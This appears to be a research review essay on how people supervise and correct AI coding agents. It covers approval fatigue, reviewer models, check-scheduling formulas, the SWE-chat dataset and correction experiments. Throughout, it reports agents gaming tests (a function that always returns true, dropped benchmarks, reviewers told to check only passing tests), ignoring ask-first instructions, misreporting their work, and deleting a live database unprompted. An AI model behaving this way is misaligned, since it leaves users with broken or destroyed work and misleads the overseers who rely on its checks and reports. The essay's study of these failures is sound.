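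OpenAI's account is less convincing as a comparison of methods. The engineers were assessing their own project, and their company sells the agent they used. No second team built the same product by steering an agent. The rise in merged pull requests may partly reflect smaller or less valuable changes. Lopopolo warns against expecting the results to carry over to other projects without a similar investment, and says nobody yet knows how the structure of a codebase written entirely by agents will hold up over years.

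The team still steers some of its work. Kotliarskyi and colleagues use interactive sessions for problems that are ambiguous or call for strong judgment. Lopopolo tells Latent Space that he interrupts agents most during the hardest reorganizations of existing code, and that he steers a lot when turning the design of an entirely new product into a working prototype. In these cases he often discovers what information was missing only when he sees the agent's work. Defenders of steering say the same about requirements in general. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on OpenAI's account published on martinfowler.com, argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most, without necessarily trying to eliminate it.

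### When there is nothing to copy

A C compiler is an unusually suitable project for unattended agents. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) points out that C already has a clear specification, good test suites, and an established compiler to compare against. Most new software has none of these. Carlini could not have divided up the kernel as he did without GCC.

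A larger project from later in the year had the same advantages. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The old version had more than 535,000 lines of code, and its test suite made a million checks that worked equally well on the new version. Two other agents reviewed each piece of translated code. They saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to look for reasons the code was wrong. According to Willison (2026), Claude Code has run on the translated version since a release on 17 June.

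This project was not fully unattended either. Sumner, who created Bun and works at its owner, Anthropic, spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude before any agent wrote code, then tried the process on three files. About two minutes into the full run, agents began disrupting each other's work with Git commands, so he had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid them. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and having Claude change the process whenever he found a problem. The project shows that the method works for more than compilers, at least when rewriting software that already has thorough tests.

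A small experiment by the programmer antirez shows how much depends on those tests. He had Claude Code write an emulator of the Z80, an old processor, with documentation and existing test programs at hand. The agent finished in 20 to 30 minutes without steering, and the emulator passed the tests. The agent then built an emulator of the ZX Spectrum, a home computer based on the Z80. This could soon run a game, but it couldn't load programs from a simulated cassette tape because the timing was wrong. The agent could no longer check its own work, as it had no easy way to run the emulator and watch the screen change as data arrived. At that point antirez had to steer it extensively. He told it how to restructure the code, and tape loading worked a few minutes later.

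In a further criticism of Carlini's experiment, antirez argues that few people use coding agents with almost no steering, and that a few well-placed interventions can completely change the quality of the result. Carlini didn't run a steered version, so his experiment can't show how much better the compiler would have been with such interventions.

Automatic checks don't always require an existing program to copy. Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, had Codex write functions that compilers use to deduce facts about a program's values. One tool measured how much each function could deduce, and another verified that it never deduced anything false. Cheating on both checks is hard because a function that deduces nothing does badly on the first, and one that guesses freely fails the second. With both tools available, Codex produced better functions than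 any Regehr had seen in a real compiler. This kind of check requires someone to know exactly what makes an answer good.

The software company StrongDM tried to build a substitute for a reference. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team there that neither writes nor reviews code by hand. At first, its agents cheated on narrow tests, for example by writing a function that always returned "true". The team switched to scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often stored them outside the codebase, because an agent can rewrite a test it has access to. A language model judges whether the results would satisfy the user. StrongDM also built working copies of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack and Jira, and can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them.

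Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person reviewed StrongDM's code, wrote the test that approved it or built the copies used for testing. GCC existed before the agents started, so their misunderstandings couldn't affect it, but a home-made reference may lack that advantage. If StrongDM's agents misunderstand how Slack behaves, they could build the same mistake into both the product and the copy of Slack, and the test would pass. OpenAI's team gets a partly independent check from its hundreds of internal users, whose bug reports it turns into new rules and tests, but users find a bug only after they have the software.

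Some qualities are also hard to test against any reference. Regehr knows of no good automatic check for a program's overall architecture or for needless complexity, and expects automatic tools to miss some security flaws. OpenAI's rules about dependencies cover part of the architecture, but people had to choose that architecture before a check could enforce it.

Even the tools an agent needs to check its work can fail in unexpected ways. Regehr has seen agents leave out inconvenient benchmarks and rewrite a tool from scratch because it wasn't at the location listed in the instructions. He recommends starting a long run only after watching the agent use its tools successfully several times in a row.

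## The case for asking the person only when it matters

Regehr's advice to watch an agent use its tools a few times and then let it run implies that oversight can loosen as the agent proves reliable. Some researchers and tool makers apply this idea to each action, and think an agent's freedom should depend on how much harm the action could do, how well the agent has handled similar work, and whether the person knows something the agent doesn't. An agent could then rewrite the inside of a function without asking, but would ask before changing the API or deleting a database.

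A stricter rule, under which a person approves every action, looks safer. In practice people stop reading what they approve.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code's manual mode. It calls the resulting problem approval fatigue, meaning that after enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

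A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful user will accept 97% of them. The users who accept most commands also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no when a prompt gives them a real choice.

Anthropic also tested how closely people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

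The testers may have been less careful than a developer with a live product at risk, because they weren't working on their own projects. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Even so, a threefold drop is hard to explain without some effect of repetition.

Smaller studies are consistent with this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. The user had turned on auto-approve in 80 of them, and the prompt gave too little information in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which the user can't learn by reading the prompt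 more carefully.

Asking about every action can also lead tired users to turn the prompts off. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Habit may affect the review of pull requests too, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether developers who read an agent's code carefully are equally careful when approving its actions.

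### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they use full auto-approve more but also interrupt the agent more often. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

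Users who trust the agent more also interrupt it more, but some of the rise from 5% to 9% may reflect a change in how they stop it rather than more frequent objections. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing the next prompt, and rarely needs to interrupt. With auto-approve on, interrupting is the main way to stop a bad action. In the API example, a new user might reject the edit that renames the first function, while an experienced user might press Escape after seeing the new name appear. Both make the same correction, but only the second counts as an interruption.

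Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent. That is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the increase in auto-approve comes from users eventually changing the setting. Anthropic also charts the two rates separately, one by session and the other by turn, so the charts don't show whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt.

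The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most turns gave users little to interrupt. The longest turns are more relevant to unattended work. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The reasons for stopping show what people contribute. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it, although SWE-chat's figures conflict with this comparison. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right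 moments.

Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action. The company profits when customers let its agent work longer, but the academic studies of permission prompts give similar reasons to doubt such a requirement.

### How often to check

A person who doesn't approve every action still has to decide how often to look. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that each check takes h minutes, that each of the agent's steps has a chance e of introducing an error, and that every step the agent takes after an error wastes c minutes. If the person checks every k steps, the checks cost h/k minutes per step. An error occurs, on average, halfway between two checks, so it spoils about k/2 steps. The total cost per step is then

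h/k + e·c·k/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

k = √(2h/(e·c))

If a check takes two minutes (h = 2), each wasted step loses half a minute (c = 0.5), and one step in a hundred has an error (e = 0.01), it is best to check about every 28 steps. At that interval, checks and wasted work together take about 8.5 seconds per step. Checking after every step would take two minutes per step, and checking every 100 steps about 16 seconds.

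A better record justifies giving an agent more freedom, but not in proportion to the drop in errors, because how often it needs checking depends on the square root of its error rate. An agent that makes a quarter as many errors needs checking half as often, about every 57 steps.

The calculation so far assumes that every check finds the error. If a check catches an existing error only half the time, the average error survives one extra interval and spoils 3k/2 steps instead of k/2. The best interval falls to about 16 steps, and the overhead rises to nearly 15 seconds per step. Someone who knows the code well spends less time on each check, which makes frequent checks more practical, but also catches more errors, so needs to check less often.

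These numbers are illustrative, and the formula behind them doesn't account for approval fatigue. It uses a fixed chance of catching an error, and a lower chance leads to more checks. If people notice less as the checks pile up, more checks could make the problem worse. Improving each check would be better, but it isn't easy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new display of an agent's work and tried it on 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

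Zhou, Roy and colleagues built a more detailed model of the same trade-off in *When Should Users Check?* (2025). They first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as travel booking and image editing. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Six said that even when they could take control at any time, they were unsure when to look. This is a problem for anyone who relies on steering alone.

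When something went wrong, these users usually confirmed whether the result was right, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The simple formula can include the search for the mistake in c, because a longer interval also leaves more steps to search.

Zhou and colleagues' model uses a separate success rate and timings for each step. It works backward from the end of the task, where there is always a check. For each earlier point, it calculates the expected time to finish for every possible position of the next check, then selects the position with the shortest time. This time includes the check itself, the remaining work if all is well, and the search, correction and repetition if it isn't, weighted by the probability of each possible first mistake. In a five-step example, the first two steps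 succeed only 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90%. The resulting schedule has a check after each of the first three steps and one after the fifth.

In a test with 48 participants and simulated agents, adding checks at points the model chose cut the average task time from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. Most participants (81%) preferred the extra checks. These saved about 29% of the time when the agent went wrong early and 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late, because a late mistake leaves little to redo.

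The first check should come early, when a misunderstood request is likely to show and almost all the work is still ahead. Checking at a fixed interval misses this point. People can also misjudge when to check. Participants expected the shopping task to need little supervision because it seemed trivial, but agents often failed at it.

The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every trial in the comparison contained an error, but about a third of runs would have had none at the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed. The simulated agents also had assumed error rates of 7% to 12.5% per step, far above the 1% in the example, and their tasks had at most 16 steps. Under the formula, the first check on a reliable coding agent would come after most of these tasks had ended.

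### Systems that decide when to ask

Both models need an estimate of how likely the agent is to go wrong, and developers rarely have one. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) present a prototype coding agent that uses its user's decisions to learn when to check in. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted to hear from the agent at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

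Hedwig's user can set fixed rules, such as never writing to the production configuration, and ordinary software enforces them whatever the model proposes. For other actions, Hedwig calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it concerns security, and how often the user has approved or denied similar changes in that project. In the published demonstration, an action scoring above 0.90 goes ahead silently, one between 0.20 and 0.90 goes ahead but is listed for later inspection, and one below 0.20 prompts a question to the user. Hedwig adjusts the weight of each feature after every decision. If the user keeps rejecting changes to an API file, it asks more often about that file, while approvals elsewhere make it ask less.

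Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 changes. Another language model judged that a cautious developer would want to be asked about four of them. Hedwig, trained on simulated decisions by such a developer, asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences in its project file, asked about only two. It went ahead with two changes to function signatures, which define how other code calls a function, despite instructions to ask first. A user who wants to keep the existing API would want to hear about these changes.

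Hedwig asked four questions of a simulated developer who wanted none, while Claude Code asked none. Each result comes from a single run, and no real developers took part, so the test is better evidence of how Hedwig works than of whether people would benefit from it.

Learning from approvals is risky because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure instead of growing trust. Hedwig assumes that a user who approves at least 90% of actions prefers fewer check-ins. Claude Code's users as a group would pass that threshold, with acceptance rates of 93% to 97%, but the group includes people who click without reading. Hedwig also records how carefully the user reviews changes, which might reduce the problem, but nobody has tested this with tired users.

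Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, have a second model review risky actions instead of asking the user, as in Claude Code's auto mode. When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent an explanation, and the agent usually tries a safer approach. The user hears about the block only if that fails.

In Anthropic's first published evaluation, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the person. In the later experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's reviewer stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%.

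*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that Cursor's version blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. The paper gives no rate for dangerous actions that the reviewer let through, so its figures show that the reviewer seldom interrupts people, but not whether it interrupts them at the right times.

A person is still needed when it's unclear what the user authorized. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) likewise cites a benchmark in which automatic reviewers missed some overreaching actions when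 requests were deliberately ambiguous. A better reviewer may recognize the ambiguity more often, but it would still need the user to clarify what they meant.

Agents can also ask for help when they get stuck. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen et al., 2026) describes a system called Reboot that was used to translate six programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. A manager agent directed other agents that translated, tested and reviewed the code. The manager asked for help when a worker called the task impossible, when repeated attempts brought no progress, or when the system failed in a way it couldn't repair.

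It did so 125 times. Another agent, standing in for the user, settled 96 of these cases, including temporary connection errors and limits on the number of attempts. The other 29 went to a person and took about five minutes each. That is less than two and a half hours of human attention over about 290 hours of running time, with roughly one question every ten hours.

Only three of the 29 questions were design decisions that needed human taste. In 17 of the others, the person clarified the task or the rules for carrying it out. In six they corrected an agent that had gone off track, and three were technical faults. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues think better instructions could have prevented most of these 26, much as advocates of unattended teams would expect.

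One of the researchers, who knew the system well, answered its questions. The running time also excludes the hours the system spent waiting for an answer, so a question asked at midnight could delay the work until morning without affecting the figures.

A more serious limitation is that the system asks only about problems it detects. All six translations passed every test supplied with the task, but only 62% to 92% of a second set that the agents never saw. The process didn't reveal the remaining faults, so no agent asked about them. In a separate trial, the team had to translate the largest program in one piece instead of in stages. The manager, which could no longer give up, told the reviewing agents to check only the tests that already passed. The final translation passed 50 of the 83 supplied tests. Anyone who depends on agents to report problems therefore needs some other check, even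 if it is only an occasional look at work the agents haven't asked about.

### Actions that need a check beforehand

So far the harm from a late check has been wasted time, which assumes that someone can undo the mistake and redo the work. This is true for most code edits. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without sending each edit to the reviewer, because version control lets people inspect the changes later. But neither a later review nor a rewind can restore a deleted database or take back a message. Checking more often doesn't help either, because the harm is complete as soon as the action has run.

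In April 2026, a coding agent working on an unrelated fix deleted a small software company's live database. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but it had treated deletion as a reasonable step toward the fix, Abdelwahab explains on the hosting provider's blog. A single request to the provider removed the data and the backups, which were stored in the same place, and the provider's system did not ask for confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The deletion took nine seconds, so a user watching the screen would have had almost no time to steer or interrupt, and a review of the finished code would have come too late.

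The provider later recovered the data. It also changed its system so that every deletion takes 48 hours to become final, according to Tom's Hardware. Deletions through the provider's website already had this delay, but those requested by programs did not. The change protects customers without adding a prompt, because a person who discovers the mistake the next morning can still reverse it. Restricting the agent's access also avoids a prompt, because an agent that cannot reach the live database cannot delete it.

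Once tools have these protections, there may be few actions left to ask about. Of nearly a million agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its public API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude judged each action on its own, without seeing the wider system, and only about half the actions involved software engineering. If the share is similar for coding agents, asking before every irreversible action would mean about one question per hundred actions, far fewer than manual mode produces.

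Whether such a question is worth asking depends on the chance that the action is wrong, the size of the loss and the chance that the person will notice. If a deletion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying 100 hours of work, the expected loss is six minutes. A two-minute check then saves time on average only if the person catches more than a third of the bad deletions. For someone who catches 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers, the check would take two minutes and save less than one on average. Removing routine prompts could therefore make the important ones more effective, if people read prompts more carefully when they are rare.

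Even with automatic review, Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers rely on. Users also need to know whether they could recover from an action, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show this. In the database case, a useful prompt would have shown that the database was the live one and that deleting it would also delete its backups.

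## What happens when people correct agents

Agents ask about only some of the decisions that matter, so users have to catch the rest themselves. *SWE-chat* is a detailed public record of how they do this. Its current version, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 real sessions by 589 users in 707 public repositories. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

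People often correct agents, but a recorded session can't show whether a correction helped, because nobody knows how the session would have ended without it. Experiments can test this by running the same task with and without a correction. So far, the corrections in these experiments have mostly come from another language model.

### Who is in the data

The sessions come from developers who installed a logging tool from the company Entire and chose to publish their records. The tool stores each conversation and links it to a commit, a saved set of changes to the code. It takes snapshots during the session and compares them with the commit to work out whether the agent or the person wrote each line. To trace code that never reached a commit, the researchers replayed all the agent's edits in order, labeled each new line as the agent's, and checked which lines survived.

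These developers are early adopters working on public code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and about 69% used Claude Code. Sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent did are mostly missing from the data, because they usually left no commit. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6.

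### Interruptions and pushback

In one session, a user asked the agent to update a README file. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. In another session, the agent overlooked a field that an API already provided. The user pointed this out after the agent's turn had ended, which changed the agent's approach but not its goal.

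Users often interrupt an agent just as it is about to start changing code. In interrupted turns, 14.7% of the final tool calls were Claude Code presenting a finished plan, compared with only 0.1% of all tool calls. Some of these interruptions may simply be users declining the plan when Claude Code asked them to approve it.

The 46% pushback rate includes more than agent errors, because the researchers' definition covers users who change their minds ("on second thought, skip the tests") as well as bug reports and rejected work. A small language model labeled the prompts. On 100 prompts that people had also labeled, it correctly distinguished pushback from other prompts 79% of the time. The true rate would be about 43% if the model was equally likely to mislabel pushback and other prompts, or about 25% if its only mistakes were labeling other prompts as pushback.

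People pushed back especially often when working on visual interfaces, in 74% of prompts. This fits the argument that people often discover what they want only when they see a first version.

The rate stayed fairly level from January to September 2026, even as models improved. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions and found a decline in the breakdowns that developers' pushback revealed. Both findings can hold if users now report fewer failures but refine their requests as much as before. The study also found that in a growing share of the remaining breakdowns, the agent broke a constraint or misreported its own work. A user who relies on the agent's account of its work may not notice that anything needs correcting.

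### Why Anthropic's data show more questions

Anthropic's autonomy study found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted more often than the agent asked, whether or not the agent wrote most of the code.

The two studies may count questions differently. *SWE-chat* appears to count only those that Claude Code asks through a dedicated tool that gives the user a set of options. It probably excludes a question like "Should I update the tests as well?" when the agent just writes it at the end of its turn, whereas Anthropic's method may have included it.

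The work in *SWE-chat* also differs from the work in Anthropic's data. Agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or restructured, but in 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or a test. The 3% average includes many small requests, such as committing finished changes. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, less than half as long as in Anthropic's data, so a typical turn gave the agent less to ask about.

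The type of user may also affect how often the agent asks questions. The most common type in *SWE-chat* is what the paper calls an "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and gives precise technical instructions, leaving fewer gaps for the agent to ask about. Most *SWE-chat* sessions are also more recent than Anthropic's, and newer models or settings may have changed that rate.

### Comparing coding modes

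The researchers sorted sessions by who wrote the committed code. In vibe coding, the agent wrote at least 99% of it. In collaborative sessions, the agent and the person each wrote some. In human-only sessions, the agent wrote none of it but might have explained code or run commands. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months.

| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
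|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 min | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| Agent's code that reached the commit | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Possible vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Vibe coding looks worse than collaborative work on every measure except the share of the agent's code that users kept. But developers chose their own mode. Someone might choose vibe coding for a throwaway prototype or for a difficult job in a language they can't write, and either choice would affect cost and quality. Vibe coding was still more expensive after the researchers adjusted for the purpose of the prompts and the kind of project, but they didn't adjust for how hard the task was or how well the user knew the code.

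The cost measure also favors collaborative work. It divides the price of the agent's tokens by all committed lines, including those the person wrote, and leaves out the cost of the person's time. Agents wrote 55.3% of the committed code on average. If this is an average across sessions, agents wrote about 42% of the code in collaborative sessions, and the $0.92 per 100 committed lines becomes roughly $2.20 per 100 lines written by the agent. This adjustment removes most of the gap, though it is rough because it combines a median with an average.

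A higher share of kept code could mean that agents did better work in vibe coding sessions, or that users examined the code less. The definition of vibe coding also contributes to the difference, because a session no longer counts once a person's own lines exceed 1% of the commit. Sessions in which people rewrote much of the agent's code therefore fall into the collaborative group.

The vulnerability figures come from Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns. The researchers ran it on the project before and after each commit and counted the new findings. Vibe coding produced about one new finding per 2,100 lines, compared with one per 6,700 in collaborative work.

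A Semgrep finding is a possible flaw, not a proven one. A third of the new findings concerned a single pattern, in which a project's automated workflow refers to an outside component by a label that the component's owner can later move to different code. This is a real risk, but an attacker would first need control of the component. Another 13% concerned file paths that a program assembles without checking, which is dangerous only if an outsider can influence the path.

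The human-only rate may also be misleadingly low. The rate for all modes together is 0.13, which is possible only if vibe-coded commits account for a few percent of the scanned lines. Human-only commits must therefore contain far more lines, and if many of these are in generated or copied files, they would lower the human-only rate. The threefold gap between vibe coding and collaborative work is a good reason to check vibe-coded software more carefully, but it doesn't show that the mode caused the difference.

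Users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts in every mode, so even a fair comparison of modes would reveal little about steering. Vibe coders write almost none of the code but correct the agent about as often as other users.

### Testing a correction by itself

In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, HiSentinel, to correct a coding agent. HiSentinel reads the task, the agent's history and its next proposed action. It then allows the action, sends the agent a correction, or pauses the work to ask a person for missing information or permission. Because this happens before the action runs, HiSentinel can stop a bad edit instead of having the agent repair it later.

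HiSentinel's training data contained 5,680 decisions from recorded sessions, some of them from *SWE-chat*. A larger model that could see what happened next judged many of these decisions. HiSentinel learned to reach similar judgments using only what was known at the time.

In one test, an agent had to stop the documentation program Sphinx from warning about certain missing pages. It proposed an edit that added a condition but no code to run when the condition was met, so the old warning would still have appeared. HiSentinel blocked the edit and explained the problem. The agent then moved the check earlier in the code, and the tests passed. The agent failed the same task without HiSentinel.

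Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a single intervention per task in *PAUSE*. In 500 recorded runs, agents typically made their first edit to the project's source code 60% of the way through their actions, after reading files and reproducing the bug. PAUSE blocks this first edit and sends the record of the run so far to a second model, the planner, which writes one repair plan. The agent then continues with the plan and everything it has already learned.

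Both studies compared an agent's success with and without the intervention. Most of these tests used Qwen3-Coder, a fairly small open-weight model, as the agent. The table shows results for the larger of two HiSentinel versions. PAUSE uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its planner.

| Intervention | Agent | Tasks | Resolved alone | Resolved with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSentinel | Qwen3-Coder | 50 from SWE-bench Verified | 30% | 44% |
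| HiSentinel | Qwen3-Coder | 100 with key details removed | 23% | 33% |
| HiSentinel | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 from SWE-bench Verified | 60% | 66% |
| HiSentinel | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 with key details removed | 58% | 61% |
| PAUSE | Qwen3-Coder | 500 from SWE-bench Verified | 50.2% | 65.0% |
| PAUSE | Qwen3-Coder | 300 in nine programming languages | 28.3% | 43.0% |

The PAUSE rows used the SWE-agent harness. PAUSE also raised Qwen3-Coder's success rate on SWE-bench Verified with two other harnesses, from 45.4% to 62.2% with one and from 37.0% to 43.0% with the other.

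The results for HiSentinel are less certain because the tests were small. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved three more tasks in each test but used over 50% more tokens. When Zhao and colleagues had HiSentinel reuse stored calculations to save computing time, Qwen3-Coder resolved 18 of the 50 tasks instead of 22. If a technical change can lower the total by four tasks, a gain of three could easily be chance.

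#### Good and bad corrections

Correcting an agent frequently does not always help. On the 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HiSentinel intervened 242 times. Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of these interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. With HiSentinel, the agent completed eight tasks it had previously failed, but failed one it had previously completed. The researchers also tested an existing method in which HiSentinel's underlying model, without the special training, commented every five steps. Only three of its 284 interventions were helpful, and the agent's success rate fell from 30% to 20%.

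Patel and colleagues similarly found that results depended on the quality of the advice. They took 223 failed runs, returned each to a point shortly before the first source-code edit, and let the agent continue. The agent solved 4.0% of the tasks with no new message, 5.8% with a message suggesting that its earlier reasoning might be wrong, 5.4% with a plan from a separate copy of its own model, and 35.4% with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol.

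The agent apparently needed a better idea more than a prompt to think again. When recorded runs were resumed with plans from a weaker planner, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the agent resolved 43.4% of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, down from 45.6% in the original runs.

More frequent advice from GPT-5.6 Sol added little. A competing method, in which a model reviews the agent's work throughout the run, resolved 67.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 65.0% for PAUSE. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the reviews cost almost nine times as much as PAUSE's plans.

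The evidence on when to intervene is weaker. In 161 failed runs, intervening at the agent's last recorded reasoning step before its first source-code edit rescued 34.8%. Intervening immediately before the edit rescued 31.1%, as did intervening after nine tenths of the agent's actions. Intervening after a fifth of the actions rescued 26.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The test measured only whether the agent eventually succeeded, not how much work an earlier correction saves.

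#### From models to people

These experiments keep the task and the agent the same and change only the intervention, which studies of real sessions can't do. They show that one well-informed message can turn a failure into a success. They also suggest that a user who only writes "that's wrong" will help less than one who explains the cause and proposes a fix, although no person wrote the messages in either study.

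Part of PAUSE's gain may come from a strong adviser model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passing its solution to a weaker one. An earlier model, GPT 5.5, solved 80.5% of SWE-bench Verified on its own in the XYEval tests, well above the 65.0% that Qwen3-Coder reached with its plans. Few human developers have that kind of technical advantage over the best current agents.

People know things the planner doesn't, such as which customers depend on an old API or how a screen should look. SWE-bench Verified measures little of this, because its tests already define what counts as correct. The 100 tasks with missing details come closer to measuring it, but someone still decided the missing answers in advance.

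HiSentinel also checks every proposed action, no matter how long the task runs, whereas people usually push back after the turn is over. For developers using a strong agent, these experiments may overstate how much technical advice helps and understate the value of knowing what the software is for.

### Going back to an earlier step

Correcting an agent after a wrong turn leaves the failed attempt in its context. Restarting removes the attempt but also discards useful work. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who found both options too crude. The researchers built a third option, VibeTrace, and published it in November 2026.

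VibeTrace draws the agent's actions as a diagram, in which a user can select an earlier step and start a new branch with a different instruction. The branch keeps the history up to that step, and the original attempt stays visible for comparison. In the API example, the user could return to the step before the first rename and tell the agent to keep the existing names.

One participant used this on a web application that suggests meals. The agent had chosen colors and a visual style without asking. The participant went back to the point just before the agent started building, which preserved their earlier discussion of the features, and told it to agree on the design first. The agent asked several questions, and the new version suited the participant better. VibeTrace also turned the correction into a reusable instruction to settle the design before building, and the agent followed it in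 a later project.

Yan and colleagues tested the diagrams on 20 people, who answered questions about what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with ordinary text logs, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. Users can correct an agent more easily if they can find its mistake, but the participants didn't have to correct anything.

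A separate test ran 20 programming tasks five times each. With reusable instructions from earlier tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 65% to 68%, and its cost fell by 15.5%. The instructions were based on feedback from fixed messages, which depended on whether the agent had passed the benchmark's tests. The result is therefore about learning from past work and doesn't show whether branching is better than an ordinary correction.

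Patel and colleagues compared resuming with restarting more directly, by giving the same GPT-5.6 Sol plans to agents that resumed failed runs from an earlier point and to agents that started again. Resuming rescued 79 of the 223 failures and restarting rescued 81, but the restarted agents needed twice as many model calls. Resuming can therefore save model calls and rescue almost as many runs, at least when the agent resumes from a point before it has changed the source code.

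Getting back to that point isn't always possible. In a smaller test, Patel and colleagues tried to restore 46 recorded runs, and 17 failed the checks for correct restoration. These runs took place in isolated containers and had none of the outside effects that a rewind can't undo.

### When the task arrives in pieces

In *SWE-INTERACT*, a simulated user starts with a vague request and adds the requirements over several messages. The 75 tasks come from benchmarks that normally give the agent full instructions at the start, and the final code must pass the same tests in both versions of each task.

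Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 50.7% of the tasks when it had full instructions and 26.7% when the instructions arrived in pieces. GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, and its average cost per task rose from $2.78 to $9.84. Weaker models lost less, partly because their scores were lower to begin with. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 21.3% to 18.8%.

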